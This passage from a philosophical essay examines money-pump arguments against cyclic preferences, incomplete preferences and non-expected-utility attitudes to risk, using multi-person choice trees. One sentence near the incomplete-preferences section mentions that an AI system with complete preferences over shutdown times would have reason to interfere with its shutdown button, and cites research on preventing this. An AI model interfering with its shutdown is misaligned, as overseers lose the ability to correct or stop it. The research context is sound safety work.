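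Gustafsson's version of the proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose the brother can get his turn without anyone having chosen irrationally. Then he will be rational and take C, and the sister will expect this. By refusing B she would get C, which she likes less, so it is irrational for her to refuse. But the brother gets his turn only if she refuses, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Now suppose the sister can get her turn without the candidate having chosen irrationally. By step 1, it would be irrational for her to refuse, so she will take B. The candidate will expect this. By refusing to pay, the candidate would get B, which they like less than A⁻, so it is irrational for them to refuse. But the sister gets her turn only if the candidate refuses, which is again a contradiction.
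3. So it is irrational for the candidate to refuse, and they must pay.

The hope that both siblings would blunder and keep A doesn't make it rational for the candidate to refuse. If it did, the sister would get her turn without anyone having made a mistake, and the candidate should then trust her to take B. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also answer the objection that paying might be just as irrational as refusing. They reply that paying is clearly rational if the candidate expects the sister to take B, which the candidate may well do.

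The same proof doesn't work when the dean repeats his offers. Suppose it is rational for the candidate to refuse the first swap. The siblings will then accept the next two and end up with B. To get a contradiction, one would have to show that accepting the first swap would have led to A⁻. The weaker assumption can't establish this, because accepting may have been irrational and the assumption doesn't cover what people do after an irrational choice.

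In an earlier BI-terminating tree, from Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, people with cyclic preferences miss out on a gift. Suppose A⁺ is contract A with a $20 bonus, and A⁺ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A⁺. The dean offers to swap A for B, then B for C, then C for A⁺, and a refusal ends the offers. The brother would keep C, so the sister would keep B, so the candidate keeps A. If they had accepted all three swaps, they would have got A⁺. Nobody profits from their loss, and Rabinowicz thought at the time that an exploiter would need a tree that wasn't BI-terminating. The Upfront Money Pump replaces the lost bonus with a fee.

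Dougherty's own pump has the same design as Hedden's pump with the three pies, in which the customer prefers to accept each swap whatever she does about the others. It doesn't use backward induction. Dougherty concedes that it works only for goods that people can own several of, and only if their preferences don't depend on how many they already have. It wouldn't work on someone whose preferences among single pints of ice cream are cyclic but who ranks larger collections consistently.

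It also requires that accepting one swap doesn't affect whether the customer accepts the next. If refusing the first swap would make her refuse the others, she should refuse it and keep what she has. This condition is easier to meet with several people. Three friends in separate rooms who never learn one another's answers can't influence each other's choices, and they will still accept all three swaps.

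### A loss of more than a million dollars

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend their pump to extract any sum the dean likes. The dean starts by offering to leave the candidate with contract A for $1,000,000.02. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the next person contract B for $1,000,000.01, then the person after that contract C for $1,000,000.00, then A again for $999,999.99, and so on. The last three offers are A for 3 cents, B for 2 cents and C for 1 cent. If everyone refuses, the candidate keeps A for nothing.

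Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even when the first of each pair costs a cent more than the second, however much the contracts cost. The last person would pay 1 cent for C rather than keep A. The person before would therefore pay 2 cents for B, and the one before that would pay 3 cents for A. The dean has planned 100,000,002 offers, and the price rises by a cent with each step back, so the candidate pays more than a million dollars to keep A when the dean makes the first offer, and the dean doesn't have to make the rest.

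Few people close to ruin would care so little about money. The candidate would also have to trust the next person to trust the person after that, and so on down a line of 100 million people. But the argument against cyclic preferences works even if the loss is small. As Gustafsson says, following Schick, any payment for something the victim could have kept for free is enough.

### Whether the candidate could have kept contract A

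Gustafsson credits Howard Sobel, Teddy Seidenfeld and Lara Buchak with the objection that a victim couldn't make their later self cooperate. The objection looks even stronger when a sister and a brother make the later choices, because the candidate can pay $20 now but can't make either of them refuse.

Gustafsson replies, following Katie Steele, that the victim can't secure A because of their own cyclic preferences. We can check this by giving the siblings a different shared ranking. If they all rank A above B and B above C, the brother refuses C, the sister refuses B, and the candidate keeps A without paying. If they all rank C above A and A above B, the candidate and the sister refuse their offers, and the brother takes C. The candidate has no more control over the siblings than before, but doesn't need it to get the highest-ranked option.

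Suppose instead that the candidate and the sister have the acyclic ranking A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C, but the brother prefers C to A. He would take C, so the sister would take B, and the candidate therefore pays $20. Everyone chooses as they did when they shared cyclic preferences, so the dean couldn't tell the two families apart by watching them. But nobody's preferences are cyclic in this family, and the brother's different taste explains the loss.

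Rabinowicz describes a similar couple. The wife ranks three options in the order *y*, *x*, *z*, but her husband prefers *z* to *y*. If they start with *x*, a dealer can sell them *y*, then *z*, then *x* again, although neither has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz sees little difference between such a couple and one person at different times, and takes this as a reason not to treat exploitation as proof of irrationality. But the couple disagree about *y* and *z*, whereas the siblings with cyclic preferences agree about everything, so he would need another explanation of the siblings' loss.

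Gustafsson's argument depends on whether one person or several answer the offers. His main premise is that it is irrational to follow a plan that leads to A⁻ if you know the whole tree and could have intentionally carried out a plan of refusing every offer and keeping A. He stipulates that one person facing all three offers could have carried out any of the plans. The candidate with two siblings couldn't, because nobody can intentionally make someone else's choice. The premise therefore doesn't imply that any of the three is irrational for losing the family's $20.

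But Gustafsson's second premise is that rationality doesn't depend on luck. If certain preferences would force someone to be irrational in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Each sibling would pay the dean if they faced all three offers alone. So if the argument works against one person, it also works against the preferences of all three siblings, even though none of them has made an irrational choice. The second premise also explains why it doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such a dean.

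### Describing the outcomes more finely

Gustafsson also discusses an objection from Schick and Paul Anand. The candidate prefers A⁻ to B, but might prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". If paying the dean leads to the latter, the candidate should refuse to pay, and can do so while keeping the cyclic preferences.

Some redescriptions of this kind are reasonable. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, retells John Broome's story of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different outcomes for him, so his preferences aren't cyclic.

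But if people could always redescribe outcomes like this, no series of choices would reveal a cycle, and a rule against cycles would forbid nothing. To avoid this, Broome treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson treats them as the same only if rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. The two rules differ on outcomes so unlike each other that it would be irrational to rank them at all. Broome's rule treats these as a single outcome, which Gustafsson thinks is implausible.

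Both rules let Maurice take cowardice into account. A cycle could reappear if he also preferred the mountains to staying at home when the only alternative is Rome. A dealer seems unable to exploit this, because Maurice can never choose between those two options. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may care about cowardice but not about which alternatives he has. The dealer then only needs to offer him the mountains alongside a way to stay at home without being a coward.

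Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been able to keep A. If the candidate refuses to pay, the siblings can no longer lose the $20, so they will choose as before and the candidate will get B. The candidate therefore knows A is lost either way and should treat it as a sunk cost. Gustafsson admits that this restricts what people may care about, which purely formal decision theory doesn't do.

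This restriction is open to doubt. Many people hate being made fools of and would give something up to avoid it, and they aren't obviously irrational. But this dislike protects only the people who have it. An outcome already includes everything the decision maker cares about, so if the siblings care only about rank and money, describing A⁻ in more detail makes no difference and the candidate still pays.

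Cups of coffee that taste the same also pose a puzzle for Gustafsson's rule. Suppose you can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but you can taste the difference between one and three. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste the same to you, the rule seems to count one lump as the same outcome as two, and two as the same as three, but one as different from three. Gustafsson answers that you can tell one lump from two indirectly, because one tastes different from three and two doesn't.

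### Self-regulation

Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule for people with cyclic preferences, which he calls self-regulation. As Gustafsson describes it, the rule is to avoid, if you can, any option that might rationally lead you to something you wouldn't have chosen from all the plans at the start. No one ever has to choose A⁻ when A, B and C are also available, so a candidate who follows the rule refuses to pay the dean.

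Gustafsson objects that the proof by contradiction applies equally to people who regulate themselves. The candidate knows that the sister will take B, and the candidate prefers A⁻ to B, so the rule requires the candidate to choose the option they like less. Ahmed replies that even if this makes people irrational, they still avoid exploitation. Gustafsson rightly calls that irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it is a good answer to the question of whether the dean will make any money.

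John Cantwell's pump works even on people who follow Ahmed's rule. The candidate first chooses which of three pairs the sister will pick from: A⁻ and B, B⁻ and C, or C⁻ and A. The sister always takes the contract with the fee, although the tree also contained that contract without a fee. But the pump isn't very useful to the dean, because a family that started with A might end up with C⁻, which they prefer to A, and the dean might have given up a contract worth more to him than the fee.

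Gustafsson's own version adds a die roll that gives the candidate A, B or C with a probability of 1/3 each. Before the roll, the dean asks for $20 to go away. If the candidate refuses, the dean waits for the result and then offers the sister a swap for $40. She can have C instead of A, A instead of B, or B instead of C.

She would accept in every case, assuming the fee is too small to reverse her preferences. So the candidate has a 1/3 chance of each contract either way, but loses $40 by refusing and $20 by paying. Ahmed's rule doesn't help, because the candidate wouldn't have chosen either option at the start, when a plan with the same chances and no fee was also available. Since the candidate can't avoid both, they pay the $20.

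### Reasons for having a cycle

None of these replies will persuade someone who thinks there are good reasons for cyclic preferences. The coffee drinker might prefer less sugar when they can't taste the difference, and so prefer one lump to two and two to three. But they might also have a sweet tooth, and so prefer three lumps to one. Rabinowicz gives a similar example from George Schumm, about three boxes of Christmas ornaments that each hold a red, a blue and a green ball. Between the first and second boxes, only the blue balls look different to the buyer, who prefers the second box. Between the second and third, only the green balls look different, and the buyer prefers the third. Between the third and first, only the red balls look different, and the buyer prefers the first.

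Several people can share cyclic preferences if they all adopt the majority preferences of the same public. Majority preferences can be cyclic, as they were when three people with different discount rates voted. Three officials who always prefer what most citizens prefer could therefore all have the cycle that the dean exploits. If each of them answered one of his upfront offers, the first official would pay him.

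People can also get a cycle by preferring whichever lottery is more likely to pay more. Suppose lottery X pays $2, $4 or $9, Y pays $1, $6 or $8, and Z pays $3, $5 or $7, with the three amounts in each lottery equally likely. Then X has a 5/9 chance of paying more than Y, Y has a 5/9 chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a 5/9 chance of paying more than X. This is an example of the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used the paradox to design lotteries for an experiment testing whether people's actual preferences are cyclic.

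Other cycles come from adding up small harms. Each shortcut across a lawn saves time and does no visible damage, so one more crossing always seems worthwhile. But after a thousand crossings the lawn is ruined, and everyone would rather there had been none. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* defends the orthodox view against two versions of this argument. Gustafsson's point about indirect comparison suggests one reply. A coffee drinker who knows that three lumps taste sweeter than one, but not sweeter than two, has already noticed a difference in taste between one lump and two, so it is no longer obvious that they should compare those two cups only by how healthy they are.

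Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person can still make a reasonable choice when all the options are available at once, and vicious if they can't. Gustafsson had argued in 2013 that every cycle is a problem in such a choice, because the person will prefer another option to whatever they pick. Levy replies that preferences between pairs don't determine what someone prefers among three. Maurice could choose Rome from all three holidays, since it would make him look cultured rather than cowardly. This is a reasonable defence of someone who chooses only once, but the dean never lets anyone choose from all three contracts, and Rabinowicz points out that his pump works just as well on people whose cycles are benign.

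Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, accepts that Rabinowicz's pump would ruin a man called George, whose cyclic preferences Sobel considers reasonable. George would be safe if he could commit to a whole course of action and keep to it. Sobel thinks lacking this ability is a misfortune, but not a fault.

Rabinowicz, too, thinks that people can have good grounds for an attitude that makes them exploitable. Someone who expects to be brainwashed has good reason not to defer to their future beliefs, although a bookmaker could use this to guarantee them a loss. He notes that the comparison is weakened because people with cyclic preferences don't expect their later preferences to be worse than their present ones. This weakness seems serious, because the bookmaker profits only if the person's beliefs before and after the brainwashing differ, as Carla's and David's did, and the siblings have no such difference.

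Defenders of cycles can also ask what is so bad about ending up with A⁻. Gustafsson's answer is that the exploiter gets money for nothing. It isn't enough that the siblings prefer something else in the tree, because that would also be true if they ended up with A, B or C, and only someone who already rejects cycles would hold it against them. The exploiter's gain is clearest in the version with the die, where the siblings have the same chance of each contract whether they pay nothing, $20 or $40. Given their preferences, they can rightly say that they paid $20 to avoid losing $40. But they risked losing the $40 only because the sister would have handed it over for a swap that all three would have wanted her to make.

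## Incomplete preferences held by every mover

Laura and Mark go on holiday together every year and want the same things from a holiday. This year they can take a scuba trip to Australia (A) or a safari in Botswana (B). They can't say which is better, and they don't think the trips are equally good. Their preferences contain no cycle, so the dean's schemes wouldn't work on them. But the proof that the three siblings with the violin were safe doesn't apply to Laura and Mark, because they don't regard either trip as at least as good as the other.

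### Telling a gap from a tie

Someone who can't compare A and B in this way has a preferential gap between them, written A ∥ B. Gustafsson points out that whether someone has a gap or is indifferent makes no practical difference on its own. An expected utility maximiser whose indifferences all turned into gaps, with nothing else changed, would be no easier to exploit.

A small improvement can show whether someone is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Suppose the scuba trip now comes with $50. If Laura had been indifferent between the trips, she would now prefer the scuba trip. But she is still torn, even though she prefers the scuba trip with $50 to the same trip without it. Gustafsson's account of gaps reflects this by treating someone as indifferent if even the smallest change for the worse would end their hesitation.

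Rabinowicz models a gap in someone's preferences as indecision between several complete rankings. Suppose Laura is torn between two ways of valuing the trips. On both, the scuba trip is worth $300 to the couple, but the safari is worth $400 on one and $200 on the other. She prefers one thing to another only if it is worth more on both valuations. She therefore has no preference between the trips, and adding $50 to either one doesn't change that. Mark is torn between the same two valuations, so he and Laura have the same preferences and the same gaps.

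The test can mislead. Suppose the coffee drinker with a sweet tooth now cares only about taste. Three lumps taste better than one, but two taste the same as either. Adding two lumps to the one-lump cup therefore improves it, yet the coffee drinker still doesn't prefer it to the two-lump cup. So the test works only for people who, when indifferent between two options, would prefer either one if it were improved at all. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out exactly which conditions of rationality the test needs. They also argue that someone who passes it may still be able to choose rationally.

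### Scuba or Safari for two

In Hedden's case "Scuba or Safari", each trip has its own box. Suppose Laura decides which box gets $50, and Mark, who has watched her, then takes one box for them both.

| Laura adds $50 to | Mark takes | The couple get | Both would rather have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scuba | Scuba | Scuba and $50 | Nothing else on offer |
| Scuba | Safari | Safari | Safari and $50 |
| Safari | Scuba | Scuba | Scuba and $50 |
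| Safari | Safari | Safari and $50 | Nothing else on offer |

If Laura adds the $50 to the scuba trip, Mark must choose between scuba with the money and the safari without it. He can't compare them, so it isn't irrational for him to take the safari. But then both would rather she had added the money to the safari. She can't rule out this kind of outcome by adding it to the safari instead, because he might then take scuba without it. If they had been indifferent between the trips, Mark would have chosen whichever one came with the money.

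Mark could also take the box with the $50, and then they would lose nothing. Hedden notes that preference gaps allow the loss but don't lead to it, whereas the Russian nobleman's preferences do lead him to his. This difference matters for the No Way Out Argument, which is directed against preferences that leave people no way to avoid doing something they ought not to do. Laura and Mark can avoid the loss without choosing against any preference.

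A travel agent trying to take Laura and Mark's money would have the same trouble. Suppose Laura and Mark hold a voucher for the scuba trip. The agent offers Laura a free swap for the safari. If she accepts, he offers Mark A⁻, the scuba trip with a $20 fee, in exchange for the safari. If Mark also accepts, they have paid $20 to get back the trip they started with. But Mark may well keep the safari, and then the agent has swapped one trip for another and made no money.

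Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the victim to go along at every step. The travel agent's pump is non-forcing, and Gustafsson concedes that such pumps are implausible as ways to make money. They are also weaker as arguments, since the travel agent's pump shows only that Laura and Mark might pay, whereas the Upfront Money Pump shows that people with cyclic preferences must pay if they are rational.

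### The case for precaution

Gustafsson tries to close this gap in the argument by asking which choice is at fault when one person accepts both of the agent's swaps. He assumes that giving up A and then paying to get it back is an irrational series of choices, and that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice if the person's beliefs and preferences are in order. The second choice can't be the irrational one, because by then A is gone and A⁻ is no worse than B, so the first must be.

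Gustafsson next assumes that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually goes on to do. Giving up A is therefore irrational even for someone who then keeps the safari. This leads to a rule of precaution against trading A for a later choice between A⁻ and something you don't prefer to A⁻. He also gives a quicker argument for refusing the first swap, which is that it can lead to something worse than A but not to anything preferred to A.

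The longer argument doesn't apply to Laura and Mark, because neither of them makes both choices. The shorter argument works better for two people than for one. Someone facing both offers alone could ignore the warning and decide not to take A⁻ later, but Laura can't make that decision for Mark.

### The Precaution Money Pump

The rule of precaution protects people from the travel agent's two swaps, but Gustafsson uses it to build a forcing pump. The agent now makes up to four offers, stopping when someone accepts one. He first asks Laura for $20 to go away, which would leave the couple with A⁻. He then asks Mark for $40 to go away, which would leave them with A⁻⁻. Next he offers Laura the safari for free, and finally he offers Mark the safari with a $20 fee, B⁻. If they refuse everything, they keep A.

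| Offer | Mover | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Mark | B⁻ | A | Either |
| Third | Laura | B | B⁻ or A | Accept, as a precaution against B⁻ |
| Second | Mark | A⁻⁻ | B | Either |
| First | Laura | A⁻ | A⁻⁻ or B | Accept, as a precaution against A⁻⁻ |

Refusing the third offer might lead to B⁻, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything they prefer to B. So Laura would take the safari. Refusing the first offer might cost them $40 instead of $20, and can't lead to anything they prefer to the outcome of accepting. So she pays the $20, although they could have kept A without paying anything.

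Unlike the tree for the Upfront Money Pump, this tree isn't BI-terminating, since Mark may refuse the second offer. Gustafsson shows that the movers still need only the limited trust in one another that his earlier proof assumed. This pump also has a version that extracts a large sum.

The pump needs more assumptions than the one for cycles. One is that gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if a fee on the scuba trip doesn't end the couple's hesitation, some fee on the safari won't either. Gustafsson argues that the perplexity behind a gap should affect both sides. That seems reasonable for two holidays, but another assumption, the rule of precaution, is more doubtful.

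Suppose Laura thinks that she and Mark are each equally likely to accept or refuse any later offer they can't decide about. If all three later choices are open, refusing the first offer has an expected value of $315 if the safari is worth $400, and $240 if it is worth $200. Paying the $20 leaves them with $280 on either of her valuations. So she can't compare paying with refusing, and nothing requires her to pay. The same method leaves the three later choices open too, as she assumed. The rule of precaution requires her to pay only because it doesn't count the safari as a possible gain, although on one of her valuations it is worth $120 more than A⁻.

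Rabinowicz similarly objects to the assumption that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. Someone might swap A for B because B is better on one valuation, wrongly expecting to keep it. They might then swap B for A⁻ because A⁻ is better on the other. Each swap is reasonable on one valuation, but the series is bad on both. Gustafsson replies that if only the series were irrational, nothing would give the person a reason to avoid it at any moment when they could act. This is a good reply to someone looking for guidance, but it doesn't show that Laura made a mistake if she had good reason to expect Mark to keep the safari.

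### Never choosing below what you turned down

The best-known defence of incomplete preferences is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. It comes from *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. According to the essay, money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they rely on substantive assumptions that may be false.

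Someone facing the travel agent's two swaps alone could follow this policy easily. Once they have given up A for the safari, they won't accept A⁻, which is worse than A. In the Precaution Money Pump, they would refuse B⁻ at the fourth offer because they had turned down B at the third, and refuse A⁻⁻ at the second because they had turned down A⁻ at the first. They can foresee this, so they know that refusing the first offer will lead to A or B. A is better than A⁻, and B is no worse than A⁻. Precaution therefore requires them to refuse that offer, and the agent gets nothing.

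If there are no chance nodes, people who plan ahead can follow the policy without ever choosing against a preference. As long as their preferences aren't cyclic, a finite tree always contains an outcome to which they prefer no other. They can pick such an outcome at the start and head for it. At every later node, they still prefer nothing else they could reach, and when they arrive they have turned down nothing better. People with cyclic preferences may have no such outcome, which is why the siblings couldn't protect themselves from the dean in this way.

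The policy makes people behave as if they had fewer gaps in their preferences. Someone who has given up A treats B as if it were better than A⁻, and an observer who saw only their choices might never find a gap. But they would still have no settled preference between the trips if they faced the choice afresh, and there can be reasons to want such gaps. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses a proposal to give AI systems gaps between courses of events that differ in when someone shuts the system down. A system with complete preferences would prefer some shutdown times to others, and so would have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

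Gustafsson criticises a similar policy, which he calls the Conservative Approach. Under this policy, you follow the plan you have adopted unless you prefer not to. It is the mildest form of resolute choice, since it never requires acting against a preference. Suppose someone plans to refuse all four of the agent's offers and reaches the last, where they can keep A or take B⁻. They never preferred A to B⁻. They presumably ruled out a plan ending in B⁻ only because they could have had B for free, and now they can't. Gustafsson therefore sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan and taking B⁻. He would regard what they turned down earlier as a sunk cost.

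This is persuasive against the claim that rationality requires people to stick to their plans. But sticking to them isn't irrational either, and someone who knows they reliably do so doesn't need to pay the agent. Gustafsson notes that Rabinowicz, who proposed the approach, stressed the weaker claim that it is rational to expect to follow it. Gustafsson answers that his argument for precaution requires no assumptions about what people expect, so it should hold even for someone certain of their later choice. That seems to count against the argument, because it is hard to see why anyone should pay $20 to avoid a mistake they know they won't make.

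### A second person who turned nothing down

The policy as stated protects only a person who makes every choice alone, because it concerns the options that person has turned down. Suppose Laura has swapped the scuba trip for the safari, and the agent then offers Mark A⁻. Mark has never turned down A, so he can accept the offer without violating the policy, which costs them both $20.

They could adopt a joint version, on which neither of them chooses anything worse than what either has turned down. Mark would then need to know what Laura had refused and have a reason to care, which his preferences don't give him. He cares about the holiday and the money, and Laura's earlier choice changes neither of his options. He also learns nothing about the trips from her choice, since she had no information that he lacks. In game theory, players sometimes assume that another player's past moves were rational,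 but Gustafsson explains that this matters because it helps them predict later moves, and no moves follow Mark's choice.

Many people think that having made a decision gives you some reason to stand by it. Laura could appeal to this if she answered both offers herself, so her later time-slice may be in a better position than Mark. Hedden can't easily make this appeal on her behalf, because he treats time-slices much like different people.

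But Mark has no reason to break the joint policy either, since he doesn't prefer A⁻ to the safari. Unlike Ben or the two prisoners, he can follow the policy without giving up anything he prefers, so a promise to Laura, or just a wish to spare her the annoyance, would be enough to settle his choice.

Frank didn't need promises from Grace and Henry because he knew their preferences and trusted them to be rational. But Laura may not know which trip Mark will take, even if she knows his preferences and trusts him to be rational. If she has no other way to predict his choice, the travel agent can offer to settle the matter for $20, and she may reasonably accept.

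## Shared attitudes to risk and ambiguity

Laura had a reason to pay the travel agent because she couldn't predict Mark, but Olivia and Peter can predict each other perfectly. They care only about the balance of their joint account, they rank every prospect in the same way, and their preferences have no cycles or gaps. But they don't rank prospects by expected utility, so learning something can change which plan they both prefer. Olivia chooses before they learn it and Peter chooses afterwards, so she may pay to limit his options.

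### A sure million

Olivia and Peter would rather have $1 million for certain than a 1/2 chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they would rather have a 1/3 chance of $3 million than a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because they may get nothing either way.

Call the sure million A and the even chance of $3 million B. A 2/3 chance of B is the same as a 1/3 chance of $3 million. So the couple prefer A to B, but prefer a 2/3 chance of B to a 2/3 chance of A. This violates an axiom of expected utility theory called independence, which is close to what Hedden calls the sure-thing principle. To see the conflict, set the utility of getting nothing at 0. Preferring A to B then means that

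*u*($1 million) > ½ *u*($3 million),

and multiplying both sides by 2/3 gives

⅔ *u*($1 million) > ⅓ *u*($3 million).

So no utilities can fit both preferences.

Other theories of choice allow them. Suppose the couple value a prospect by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the chance of doing at least that well:

| Chance | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
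|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |

An even chance of $3 million is then worth 0.3 × $3 million = $900,000 to them, less than the sure million. A 1/3 chance of $3 million is worth $600,000, and a 2/3 chance of $1 million is worth $500,000. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory works like this but measures the improvements in utility instead of money.

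### Paying to prevent a sale

Now suppose the couple own a ticket whose payout depends on a wheel with a 2/3 chance of stopping on green. If the wheel stops on green, a coin toss decides whether the ticket pays $3 million or nothing. Otherwise the ticket pays nothing. A dealer explains that if the wheel stops on green, he will offer Peter $1 million for the ticket before the toss. He will not make this offer if Olivia pays him $1,000 before the spin.

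| Mover | Accepting leads to | Refusing leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter, after green | $1 million | Even chance of $3 million, worth $900,000 | Accept |
| Olivia, before the spin | 1/3 chance of $3 million, less $1,000, worth $599,000 | 2/3 chance of $1 million, worth $500,000 | Accept |

Olivia pays $1,000 to keep a ticket that they would have kept for free if they had both refused, so they end up $1,000 worse off whatever the outcome of the wheel and the coin. With these weights, she would have been willing to pay almost $100,000.

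This is Gustafsson's Independence Money Pump with two people instead of one. As in the Upfront Money Pump, Olivia needs to trust Peter only if he can get his turn without an earlier irrational choice.

Anna paid the dealer because Ben liked a different painting, but Olivia and Peter have the same preferences. Before the spin, they both prefer planning to keep the ticket to planning to sell it if the wheel stops on green. After it stops on green, they both prefer to sell. Peter would therefore also pay the $1,000 if the dealer asked him before the spin, and Olivia would also sell if she had to answer after green.

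The proof that covered the siblings with the violin doesn't apply to the wheel, because combining the best plans for each event no longer gives the best plan for the whole tree. For Olivia and Peter, the coin toss is worth $900,000 after green and $600,000 before the spin. The million they would get by selling is certain after green, but it isn't certain before the spin, when it is worth only $500,000 to them. Selling is therefore the better choice after green, even though planning to sell is the worse option before the spin.

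### Allais's lotteries

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example of such preferences in 1953. In one version, people compare four lotteries, whose prizes depend on which of three events happens:

| | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery 1** | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Lottery 2** | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| **Lottery 3** | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
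| **Lottery 4** | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2 but prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3. This also conflicts with expected utility theory, because the lotteries in each pair differ only in the first two columns, and in those columns lottery 3 is the same as lottery 1 and lottery 4 is the same as lottery 2.

A defender of Olivia's choice could say that she got something for her $1,000, since Peter would otherwise have left them with a prospect they like less. This defence is weaker against another of Gustafsson's pumps. Suppose Olivia and Peter have Allais's preferences, and a coin toss will give them lottery 3 on heads and lottery 2 on tails. After the toss, a dealer will offer Peter a swap for $2, from lottery 3 to lottery 4 or from lottery 2 to lottery 1. Peter will accept either swap.

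Before the toss, though, the couple has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without these swaps. Olivia therefore pays the dealer $1 to call off the offers, which saves the couple the $2 that Peter would have spent on the swaps.

### Gambles offered one at a time

Samuelson's colleague would have accepted a hundred even chances of winning $200 or losing $100, but not one. With the weights in the first table, Olivia and Peter have much the same attitude, except that two gambles are enough for them. A single gamble is worth −$100 + 0.3 × $300 = −$10 to them, whatever their balance. Two together give them a 3/4 chance of winning at least $100 and a 1/4 chance of winning $400, so the pair is worth

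−$200 + 0.6 × $300 + 0.15 × $300 = $25.

Suppose someone offers Olivia one gamble and then, once its result is known, offers Peter another. Peter will refuse, because a single gamble is worth −$10 to him whether they won or lost the first. If Olivia accepted, they would have only one gamble, so she refuses too. A broker can charge her $10 to bind Peter to accepting. She agrees, because two gambles are worth $15 after the fee. But they could have had both gambles without paying the fee if each had accepted.

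The broker could earn the same fee just by hiding the first result until Peter has answered. If Peter knows that Olivia has accepted, but not whether they won, he has to choose between one gamble, worth −$10, and two, worth $25, so he accepts.

Stefánsson likewise thinks the colleague should be willing to pay to remove his later option of refusing, or to turn the series into a single choice. He compares the colleague's position to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each act in their own interest ruin a shared pasture. On his analysis, the first time-slice would accept its gamble if it expected all the others to accept theirs, so it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. The hundredth would refuse even if all the others had accepted.

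Whether these time-slices share preferences depends on why the colleague refuses a single gamble. Stefánsson's formal assumptions do not settle this, because they cover only how each time-slice compares accepting its own gamble with refusing it.

If the colleague cares about his final wealth and weighs chances as Olivia and Peter do, his time-slices rank all prospects alike. The hundredth time-slice disagrees with the first about the last gamble only because it knows how the other ninety-nine gambles turned out, and the first would agree with it if it knew too. Andy and Betty, by contrast, would still want different things if they knew the same facts.

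But the colleague may instead hate ending up with less than he currently has. After winning $200, he would count falling to $100 above his starting wealth as a loss, although at the start he would have counted the same final wealth as a gain. His time-slices would rank the same prospects of final wealth differently, which would make him more like Nora, who always gave extra weight to the current day.

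### Known and unknown chances

Olivia and Peter knew the chance of every outcome. People often don't, and many dislike relying on evidence that gives little guidance about the chances. Elga and Gustafsson imagine a patient choosing between a well-studied procedure, which has exactly a 50% chance of curing them, and two new ones. Exactly one of the new procedures would work, but nobody knows how likely each is to be the one that does. A patient who prefers the well-studied procedure to each of the new ones is ambiguity-averse.

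Rosa and Sam, who also share a bank account, are ambiguity-averse about money. An urn holds 100 balls, of which between 30 and 70 are red and the rest are black. They would rather have a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads than one that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red. They would also rather bet on tails than on black for the same prize. No single probability of red can explain both preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below 1/2. Daniel Ellsberg drew attention to preferences like these in 1961.

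Maxmin expected utility is one theory that allows them. It represents people's uncertainty with a set of probabilities and values each bet at its lowest expected utility across the set. If Rosa and Sam's utility is the number of dollars they get, a $100 ticket on heads is worth $50 to them. A $100 ticket on red is worth only $30, because the probability of red might be as low as 0.3, and a ticket on black is worth $30 for the same reason.

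### Paying not to know

Rosa and Sam own the ticket on heads. A machine will toss the coin, draw the ball independently, and announce only whether they match, where heads matches red and tails matches black.

If the probability of red is *q*, the probability of a match is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½. The probability of heads given a match is therefore ½*q* ÷ ½ = *q*, and given a mismatch it is 1 − *q*. Since *q* could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability of heads could also be anywhere in that range after either announcement. The couple's ticket therefore drops in value from $50 to $30 whatever the machine announces.

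A dealer who knows no more than Rosa and Sam says that he will offer Sam $40 for their ticket after the announcement. He will cancel both the announcement and the offer if Rosa pays him $5 now. If she refuses, Sam will sell, because he will value the ticket at only $30 after the announcement, and they will end up with $40. If she pays, they will keep a ticket that she values at $50, less the $5 fee. She therefore pays, although they would have kept the ticket for free if she had refused to pay and Sam had refused to sell.

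A naive Rosa would lose money in another way. If she started with $41, she would spend it on the ticket, intending to keep the ticket. After the announcement, Sam would sell it for $40.

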